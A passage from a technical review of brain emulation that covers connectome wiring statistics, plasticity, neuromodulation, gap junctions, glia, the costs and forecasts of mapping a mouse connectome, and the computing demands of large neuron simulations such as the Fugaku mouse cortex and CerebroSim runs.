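For three of the four classes, cell shape alone allows many connections that the cells don't make. Reimann and colleagues added a rule that deletes these connections, producing the rewired version that Isbister and colleagues simulated. The rule reproduces the measured preferences because the modellers fitted it to them. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* suggests that neurons combine overlap, shape and selectivity in proportions that depend on the cell type.

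Overlap works better for excitatory cells, which make most of the synapses. In *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* (2026), Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues start from the fact that an axon is continuous, so if it reaches one cell, it is more likely to reach the cell next door. In the rat model, the chance of a potential connection between cells more than 250 micrometres apart was below 20 percent, but almost 40 percent if the target's nearest neighbour was already connected. The same pattern appeared in 1,680 proofread MICrONS axons. A simple algorithm that spreads connections from neighbour to neighbour reproduced several features of the real network, including its tightly connected groups, which models based only on distance did not reproduce.

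This result supports using the Blue Brain method to get the statistics of excitatory wiring right, but not to identify individual connections. In the MICrONS network, about 19 of every 20 pairs of neurons whose shapes would allow a connection do not have one. *Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics* reports a similar result at a finer scale. Under its best-fitting rule, an axon and a dendrite that pass through the same cubic micrometre form a synapse only about 30 percent of the time.

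Modelers cannot safely rely on measured connection rates, because studies can disagree. One electrode survey found no connections between layer 5 pyramidal cells in adult mouse visual cortex, while Reimann and Egas Santander's group found a connection rate of 6.5 percent in the MICrONS data from the same area.

### Plasticity

Detailed models usually include short-term depression and facilitation, but most leave out long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse that can follow when the two cells it connects are active together) and its opposite, long-term depression. They also leave out the growth and loss of synapses.

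There is good evidence that these changes matter for behaviour. Long-term potentiation in the hippocampus requires NMDA receptors, and rats have trouble learning the position of a hidden platform in a water tank when experimenters block those receptors.

A wiring map holds traces of past learning, though they are hard to interpret. When an axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite, both undergo nearly the same activity, so repeated strengthening should have made them large and similar in size. Motta and colleagues compared 5,290 such pairs with random pairs of synapses and found that 16 to 20 percent were in the range where large, similar pairs were more common than chance would predict. This is an upper limit on the share that strong potentiation could have shaped, because some pairs would be in that range by chance. An emulation also needs rules for how synapses will change, which a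 map of a single moment does not provide.

In the Blue Brain Project's rat cortex model, András Ecker and colleagues gave the excitatory synapses a rule in which the calcium entering each synapse determines whether it strengthens or weakens. They then presented repeated stimuli for some minutes of simulated time. Only a small share of synapses changed, firing rates stayed stable without any added mechanism to stabilize them, and the network's responses became more reliable and more specific to each stimulus. Synapses changed most between cells that fired together and where they sat close together on a dendrite. The MICrONS data supported some of the group's predictions.

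The stability is encouraging, because simple learning rules often drive networks into constant firing or silence. But the simulation covered only a few minutes, while memories take days to stabilize, and the model could not grow new synapses. Reimann and colleagues estimate how much such rewiring is possible. Inhibitory cells that target cell bodies have about three times as many suitable contacts as they use, so they could change partners and still target cell bodies. Cells that target other inhibitory cells already use nearly all of their suitable contacts.

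### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

Small groups of cells deep in the brain supply much of the cortex with neuromodulators such as noradrenaline, dopamine and acetylcholine, which change how other cells' ion channels and synapses work. Neuropeptides spread further and last longer.

The strongest evidence that neuromodulators change activity comes from small circuits where experimenters can remove them. The lobster's pyloric rhythm slows or stops when experimenters cut off its normal supply of neuromodulators, and different modulators restore it in different forms without any change in wiring. The drop in firing when experimenters blocked noradrenaline in moving mice is further evidence, as are the peptide effects in the worm and the fly.

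A detailed model can represent a modulator by changing a conductance, as the motor cortex model did for Ih. But the models lack data on which cells have which receptors, how far modulators spread, and how strongly each receptor affects each channel. Zanichelli and colleagues say that tracking modulators and peptides in a living brain at scale is even harder than recording spikes. Without these data, a modeller can set the model to "awake" or "moving" by hand, but the model can't change state by itself.

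### Gap junctions

The current through a gap junction is proportional to the difference between the two cells' voltages. In the mammalian cortex, gap junctions mainly join inhibitory cells of the same type. c302 and some Blue Brain models of other brain regions include gap junctions, but Blue Brain's 2015 cortex model did not.

Gap junctions are difficult to find in the images. The two membranes at a gap junction are only 2 to 4 nanometres apart, and the MICrONS team reduced its aligned images to a resolution of 8 nanometres to save space. The large fly maps don't include gap junctions either.

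Gap junctions between neurons affect brain activity. Slices of hippocampus from mice that lack connexin 36, the protein in most of these junctions, produce weaker gamma rhythms. Flies with a mutation in a gap junction gene lose the fast pathway that triggers their escape jump. A modeller working from a wiring map without gap junctions would have no reason to expect that pathway to be fast.

### Glia

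Among glia, astrocytes remove neurotransmitter and potassium from the fluid around neurons, oligodendrocytes wrap axons in insulation that speeds up spikes, and microglia remove synapses. Detailed network models usually replace these processes with constants, so transmitter disappears at a fixed rate, ion concentrations stay the same, and each connection has a fixed delay. These constants may be good enough for a second of ordinary activity but would be a poor choice for a seizure, when potassium builds up outside the cells.

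A 2019 experiment on young zebrafish showed that glia can help control behavior as well as support neurons. The fish swam in a virtual environment where their movements had no effect, and they eventually gave up. Noradrenaline neurons responded to each failed attempt, causing calcium to build up in a type of astrocyte. Activating those astrocytes made the fish stop swimming, and disabling them made the fish keep trying for longer. A model without glia would not reproduce the decision to give up, even if it simulated every neuron perfectly.

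MICrONS contains traced astrocytes and microglia, so their shapes are available. What they do from moment to moment is not in the images.

### Why no one can record a whole mammalian brain

If researchers could record every neuron, they could at least fit a model's unknown values to the recordings. But no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal, and in mammals the obstacles are physical.

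Electrodes have to enter the tissue, and a typical array records up to about 1,000 neurons. Covering a mouse brain would take about 70,000 arrays, which would destroy much of the tissue they were recording. Light does less damage but scatters in tissue, so microscopes produce clear images only near the surface, and experimenters have to remove overlying tissue to look deeper. The best optical recordings follow about a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Schons estimates that a mouse brain requires recording 70 million neurons 200 times a second, or 14 billion measurements per second, which is 700 times more. For a human brain, the figure is 17 trillion.

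Researchers can map wiring after death by cutting the brain into pieces, but they have to record activity while the brain is alive. For brains larger than about a cubic millimetre, Schons therefore expects modellers to infer each neuron's activity from its structure and molecules. They would record activity in small volumes of tissue, trace the wiring of the same volumes, train a model to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure, and apply it to brains for which they have only structural data.

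Schons calls this speculative and surprisingly little explored, and Zanichelli and colleagues call it unsolved. Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system is encouraging, but its modellers knew what that system does and could train the model to do it. Different combinations of cell properties can produce the same activity, which is called degeneracy, so even good predictions of activity would leave some of a cell's properties undetermined. Molecular labels might determine some of them.

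### What a mouse connectome would cost

Costs per neuron have dropped a long way since the first worm map, but larger neurons cost more to trace.

| Map | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | About $16,500 |
| Recent fly and young zebrafish projects | About $100 |
| Rodent today, proofreading only | About $1,000 |
| Needed for a $1 billion mouse connectome | About $10 |
| Needed for a $1 billion human connectome | About $0.01 |

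According to Schons, a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, which is consistent with the labour spent proofreading the male fly. A mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain with the methods of the time. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of the brain's 70 million neurons. The whole project could take 17 years. Schons puts today's cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at $1,000, or $70 billion for the whole brain. The Wellcome estimate may therefore already have assumed some progress.

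PATHFINDER, a program Google Research released in May 2025, is designed to reduce this largest item, human proofreading. It joins traced fragments into neurons, using a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to reject joins that would produce unrealistic shapes. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, allowing 67,200 cubic micrometres to be proofread per hour. If that means an hour of one person's time, proofreading a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres would still take 6.5 million hours, or about 3,300 working years, and cost $130 million at $20 an hour.

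Schons describes a way to map a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, using PATHFINDER, barcodes and expansion microscopy, but later in the same essay puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure fits the arithmetic better, unless barcodes remove most of the remaining human work. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports that adding synthetic neurons to the training data has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate, but that people still need years to verify a fly brain.

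### Forecasts

| Made in | Forecast | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Wellcome Trust | Mouse connectome in up to 17 years | Electron microscopes and mostly human proofreading |
| 2023, US National Institutes of Health | A thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033 | The programme's own targets |
| 2026, Schons | Accurate emulation of a fly or young zebrafish in 3 to 8 years | About $100 million, automated proofreading, and activity and wiring from the same animals |
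| 2026, Schons | First convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion | Success with the smaller animal first |

Schons bases these dates on conversations with experts and on trend lines. The mouse could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer than forecast. Schons forecasts a human in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but this could take 20 to 50 years longer. Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices, so the human forecast assumes that prices will keep falling.

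The connectome forecasts are more reliable than the emulation forecasts because the remaining work on connectomes consists of steps that people have already done on a smaller scale. The Wellcome estimate was soon out of date because its largest cost was human labour, which software reduced within two years. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the rest of the pipeline as much, since chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be stained, expanded and imaged. The emulation forecasts also depend on someone learning to infer a neuron's function from its structure, and there is no past trend from which to predict when that will happen.

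Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a single large grant could shift the projected dates for a fly emulation by years. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, so they would represent a typical fly or mouse, without any particular animal's memories.

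## Supercomputer runs and the computing needed for larger brains

Brain simulations have grown much faster than maps of real brains, because modellers can fill gaps in the data with statistical rules and run the result on as many processors as they can get. The largest network of branching neurons so far covers the whole mouse cortex, and the largest networks of point neurons have as many cells as a human brain.

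### The whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented the mouse simulation in November 2025 at SC25, a supercomputing conference. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications led the project, which used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the Allen Institute supplied data on cell types and connections between areas, its Brain Modeling ToolKit turned the data into a network, and a new simulator called Neulite ran the network.

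The model has 86 cortical areas, 26 billion synapses and 9 million neurons, about twice as many neurons as the rat cortex model by Isbister and colleagues. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments. According to the university's Japanese press release, the cell models include 15 types of ion channel and track the calcium concentration inside the cell.

A supercomputer consists of separate computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that the mouse simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes and sustained an estimated 7.3 petaflop/s, or 7.3 million billion arithmetic operations per second. That is less than 2 percent of those nodes' maximum speed, mostly because processors in a brain simulation spend their time waiting for data.

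Arkhipov told GeekWire that one second of simulated activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute, and that models this detailed commonly run thousands of times slower than real time. The Allen Institute's earlier model of visual cortex ran 5,400 times slower than real time on 384 processor cores.

Most of this improvement comes from using more processors. For each simulated second, the visual cortex model took about 40 seconds of core time per branching neuron. Fugaku has about 48 cores per node, so the mouse simulation used 7 million cores and took about 25 seconds of core time per neuron. The comparison is rough because the two machines' cores differ in speed, but the core time per neuron has clearly not dropped a hundredfold.

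The simulation used 7 million cores for 9 million neurons, or about 1.3 neurons per core. Adding cores could hardly speed it up unless Neulite split single neurons among cores, which would then have to exchange voltages at every time step. On processors like Fugaku's, about 32 times slower than real time may therefore be close to the fastest this method can run, however large the machine.

### What the simulation left out

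Neulite is fast partly because it does so little. Neulite is a small program written in C that runs on anything from a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, to a supercomputer. The network is built by separate software, and only the finished files go to the supercomputer. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* lists what the simulator accepts:

| Feature | What Neulite supports |
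|---|---|
| Cells | Branching cells with the main ion channels around the cell body |
| Axon | A simplified stand-in for the traced one |
| Synapses | One type, whose conductance rises and decays exponentially |
| Synapse positions | Chosen at random within the rules of the network |
| Input from outside | Constant current only, no recorded spike trains |
| Delays | Whole numbers only |

Two of these restrictions limit what the compartments add. Because the main ion channels are near the cell body, the dendrites can't produce the calcium spikes that Hay and colleagues' cell uses to detect coinciding inputs. Because the model has only one type of synapse, it also lacks NMDA channels, whose magnesium block depends on voltage. Those channels accounted for most of the complexity of a cortical cell in the deep-network experiment described earlier. The Fugaku model therefore simulates hundreds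 of compartments per neuron but omits the two mechanisms that make dendrites hardest to replace with something simpler. Its branches still delay and weaken signals according to where they arrive, and they produce currents at realistic depths.

Constant current also limits what the network can do. The Allen Institute says its animation of the simulation shows the cortex in a resting state, meaning spontaneous activity with no task or stimulus. Arkhipov said the model lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators and a detailed representation of sensory input. He said that all three need much more data than exists now, although modellers could start testing approximations.

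The press releases mention studying Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and consciousness as possible uses, but early work with the model is more modest. ScienceAlert's *Supercomputer creates one of the most realistic virtual brains ever seen* reports that the team has used it to study how brain waves synchronise and how the two hemispheres interact. These findings apply only to the model until someone checks them in mice.

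Arkhipov told GeekWire that being able to run a model this large doesn't make it "complete or accurate". The slowdown and petaflop figures show that a computer can solve nearly 10 million sets of cable equations together in a tolerable time. Both would be much the same if every channel density were wrong by a factor of two, because the computer would do the same arithmetic with different numbers.

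Errors in a model's biology can still affect its speed, because the amount of communication depends on how often the neurons spike and whether they spike together. A network that is too quiet will run faster than a realistic one, and a network that falls into synchronised bursts, as the full rat cortex model did at higher firing rates, will send many messages at once. The accuracy of the slowdown as an estimate for a real mouse cortex therefore depends on how realistic the model's firing rates are.

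### Other simulators and human-scale networks

CoreNEURON, the reduced engine described in EBRAINS's *CoreNeuron*, and Arbor both give up some of NEURON's flexibility for speed. Neulite gives up more, supporting only one family of cell models and one kind of synapse. Adding NMDA channels or active dendrites to it would probably reduce the speed that made the mouse simulation possible.

Graphics processors (GPUs) can also speed up simulations, since they do thousands of simple calculations at once. *BrainFuse* (2026) describes a well-known network model of a patch of cortex with its point neurons replaced by Hodgkin–Huxley neurons. The model ran on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, with 1.5 times the throughput of an earlier simulation of the original network and much lower energy use. Throughput here means speed multiplied by the number of copies running side by side,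 so a single copy did not necessarily run 1.5 times faster. Running several copies at once is useful for testing parameter values but does not shorten a long simulation.

Point neurons need far less computing, and two groups have run networks with 86 billion of them, the number in a human brain.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, branching neurons | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | 145,728 nodes |
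| Digital Brain (Lu and colleagues, 2024), point neurons | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 14,012 GPUs |
| CerebroSim (Feng and colleagues, 2026), point neurons | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | 18,432 nodes |

Feng and colleagues ran CerebroSim on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, and sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1 percent of the theoretical maximum of the nodes they used. They divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks and gave each a number of neurons proportional to its grey matter in an MRI scan. They set the strength of the connections between blocks from diffusion imaging, which estimates the paths of nerve fibres from the movement of water. Inside each block, leaky integrate-and-fire neurons follow a standard wiring scheme for a patch of cortex. The synapses stay fixed because the group considered the biological evidence too limited to set plasticity parameters for a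 whole brain.

The paper mainly reports how well CerebroSim scales. In a weak-scaling test, the network grows with the machine, and ideally the computing time stays the same. CerebroSim kept 91 percent of the ideal efficiency from 144 to 18,432 nodes, or 77 percent including the time to set up and finish the run. In a strong-scaling test, the network stays the same size while the machine grows. The whole-brain network ran about 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes. Feng and colleagues give computing rates and scaling efficiencies, but these aren't enough to work out how much slower than real time the simulation ran.

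There is much less evidence that the network behaves like a brain. The paper shows spikes from 5,638 neurons in the touch area under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings, and describes the epileptic activity as more clustered and less stable. It also acknowledges an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking networks and fMRI signals, which it expects better models of the link between neural activity and blood flow to reduce. By the 2025 survey's criteria, a network wired from MRI is a long way from an emulation, because diffusion imaging gives the rough strength of a bundle of fibres but doesn't show which neurons connect.

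### Memory, messages and the time step

A point-neuron network must store at least three numbers per synapse, for its target, strength and delay. At 4 bytes per number, 100 trillion synapses take 1.2 petabytes. The neurons take only a few terabytes.

Feng and colleagues avoid storing most of the synapse data. When a neuron spikes, the program uses the neuron's number as a seed for a random-number generator and regenerates the same list of synapses every time. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. The method works only if the synapses follow a statistical rule and never change. In an emulation, the synapses come from a traced brain and can strengthen or weaken with experience, so the computer has to store every one. The memory needed for 100 trillion random synapses is therefore a poor guide to the memory needed for an emulation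 of the same size.

Detailed neurons need much more memory. The branching cell counted earlier has about 4,800 state variables for its compartments and 18,000 for its synapses. At 4 bytes each, that is about 91 kilobytes per neuron, 6.4 terabytes for a mouse brain and 7.8 petabytes for a human brain. For comparison, the supercomputer El Capitan has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

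Reading a model's data from memory takes longer than doing arithmetic on it. A detailed model of the human brain wouldn't fit in the fast memory of the 18,432 LineShine nodes. If it did, the nodes could together read about 147 petabytes per second, so reading the model's 7.8 petabytes once would take about 0.05 seconds. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, the computer would have to do this 10,000 times per simulated second, which would take about 530 seconds. The simulation would therefore run at least 530 times slower than real time, not counting the arithmetic. With the 0.025-millisecond step common in detailed models, the slowdown would be four times as large.

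For decades, the computing speed of supercomputers has grown faster than their memory and the connections between their chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has improved about threefold every two years, while memory speed has improved 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan can do about 42,400 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator could in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

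Communication between nodes is the second limit. A cell's spike has to reach every node that holds one of that cell's targets. The CerebroSim run had 16 processes (separately running copies of the program) on each node, and a typical process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others in messages averaging 357 bytes. Supercomputer networks work best with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so the group estimated that such small messages would use only about 4 percent of the available bandwidth.

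CerebroSim takes advantage of the time a spike needs to travel along an axon. This delay averages about 76 time steps in the model, so messages don't have to arrive immediately. The program passes them through intermediate nodes that bundle them together, sends the urgent ones first and uses spare capacity to send others early. Compared with standard communication software, this made the whole program 59 to 262 percent faster. But when half a brain was spread over all 18,432 nodes, each node had so little computing to do that its processors finished before the messages arrived, and efficiency fell to 71 percent.

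Gap junctions would make communication between nodes harder. Current flows through them continuously and without delay, so nodes holding cells joined by a gap junction would have to exchange voltages at every time step. Modellers could reduce this communication by keeping joined cells on the same node, but in cortex these junctions link inhibitory cells into networks that may be too large for one node.

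The time step also limits a simulation's speed, because each step needs the result of the one before it and adding processors can't make the steps run in parallel. With a step of 0.025 milliseconds, a simulation running 32 times slower than real time has 0.8 milliseconds to compute each step. In real time, it would have only 0.025 milliseconds to update every compartment and deliver any messages that are due.

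NEURON can automatically adjust its time step to keep the error within a set limit, which helps when simulating a single cell that is silent most of the time. In a network, each arriving spike suddenly changes a conductance, which requires short steps. A neuron with 2,900 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.34 milliseconds on average, so it rarely has a quiet period long enough for a long step.

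An event-driven simulator avoids some of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could cut the computing needed for a whole brain by several orders of magnitude, even if the neurons still need an update at every step. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of spiking neurons in hardware, already work this way. The largest such system they describe, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 110 synapses per neuron. The approach suits point neurons best, because the voltage and gates of a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron change continuously. In a large network with high firing rates, managing the events can also take as much computing as the method avoids.

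### Scaling up from the mouse cortex

The Fugaku simulation ran at 7.3 petaflop/s and 32 times slower than real time, so one simulated second took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 26 billion per neuron. The table uses these figures to make rough estimates for larger brains. It assumes that every neuron has as many compartments and synapses as in the mouse cortex and needs as much computation, that computing time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and that the computer has the same 145,728 nodes but unlimited memory.

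| Brain | Neurons | Time to compute one second | Sustained speed needed for real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 32 seconds | 0.23 exaflop/s |
| Mouse, whole | 70 million | 4 minutes | 1.8 exaflop/s |
| Macaque monkey | 6 billion | 6 hours | 160 exaflop/s |
| Human | 86 billion | 3.5 days | 2,200 exaflop/s |

An exaflop/s is 1,000 petaflop/s. These are sustained speeds, so a machine that achieves 2 percent of its peak, as Fugaku did, would need a peak 50 times higher. At that efficiency, simulating a whole mouse brain in real time would take a machine with a peak of roughly 90 exaflop/s, about 50 times that of El Capitan. Its processors would also have to be fast enough to finish each neuron's update on time, since adding cores stops helping at about one neuron per core.

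Most of the human brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses, so the table overstates the computing they need. Simulating one second of the human cortex alone, which has 16 billion neurons according to Feng and colleagues and 21 billion according to Arkhipov, would take 16 to 21 hours. The table also understates some of the work, because human cortical neurons have larger dendrites than mouse neurons and the model leaves out active dendrites, NMDA channels, plasticity and neuromodulators. However, the time might grow more slowly than the number of neurons, because with so few neurons per core Fugaku probably spent part of its time on communication.

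Arkhipov told GeekWire that a simulation of a whole macaque brain could fit on Fugaku. By the table's figures, the machine could hold the simulation but would take about two weeks to compute one minute of the monkey's brain activity.

Zanichelli and colleagues, including Arkhipov, estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes far less, around 0.1 petaflop/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. That is about 18,000 times less computing than the scaled Fugaku figure. Much of the difference comes from the choice of neuron model. Their estimate covers point neurons and neurons with five compartments, and they say that hundreds of compartments would increase the computing needed in proportion, perhaps a hundredfold. That leaves another factor of nearly 200. Their method counts the operations in the core equations, and they warn that a program on real hardware can perform very differently. The Fugaku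 slowdown is also an upper limit. Still, a detailed emulation will probably need much more computing than operation counts alone would indicate.

If a human neuron needed as much computing and memory as a mouse neuron, their figures would imply about 26 to 340 petaflop/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes for a human brain. They think this would take a cluster near the size of Colossus, which the AI company xAI built with 100,000 GPUs to train language models. The estimates assume 16-bit arithmetic, which is the fastest kind on such clusters. Detailed neuron models often need more precision, because the voltage changes very little in each short time step and the rounding errors add up.

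The 2008 roadmap put the computing needed for a human brain between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The scaled Fugaku figure, about 2 × 10²¹, is within that range. Most of the uncertainty is biological, so faster computers won't reduce it. The requirement would fall a hundredfold if the simplification experiments show that a handful of compartments per neuron is enough, but it would rise by far more than that if emulation needs the chemistry inside the cell.

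### What a slowdown of 32 allows

A 32-fold slowdown is good enough for short experiments. A flash of 250 milliseconds takes 8 seconds to simulate, and a thousand one-second trials take about 9 hours. But the simulation occupies nearly all of one of the world's largest computers, and fitting a model to recordings can take thousands of trials, with the parameters changed after each one. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) argues that the growing power of large spiking models does not remove the need for reduced descriptions. That need is clear in fitting, where modellers could search for good parameters with a reduced version of the network and use the detailed one only for the final candidates.

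Longer experiments are out of reach at this speed:

| Simulated time | Mouse cortex (32 times slower) | Whole mouse brain (250 times slower) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 32 minutes | 4 hours |
| 1 hour | 32 hours | 10 days |
| 1 day | 32 days | 8 months |
| 1 year | 32 years | 250 years |

A human brain on the same hypothetical machine would need about 840 years for a single day.

The length of simulated time matters because some of the behaviour that distinguishes an emulation from a snapshot takes days. Memories take that long to stabilise, animals sleep and wake on a daily cycle, and a small flaw in a learning rule may take an hour to push the network into silence or seizures. A mouse emulation that can run for only a few minutes could pass tests of its responses to images, but researchers could not find out whether it would remember anything the next day.

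Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern GPU could simulate the brain of a worm or a fly, with either point neurons or five compartments per cell. A laboratory could run many copies of a fly brain in parallel for simulated days, each with a different learning rule or set of peptide signals, and compare them with real flies that had learned the same task.
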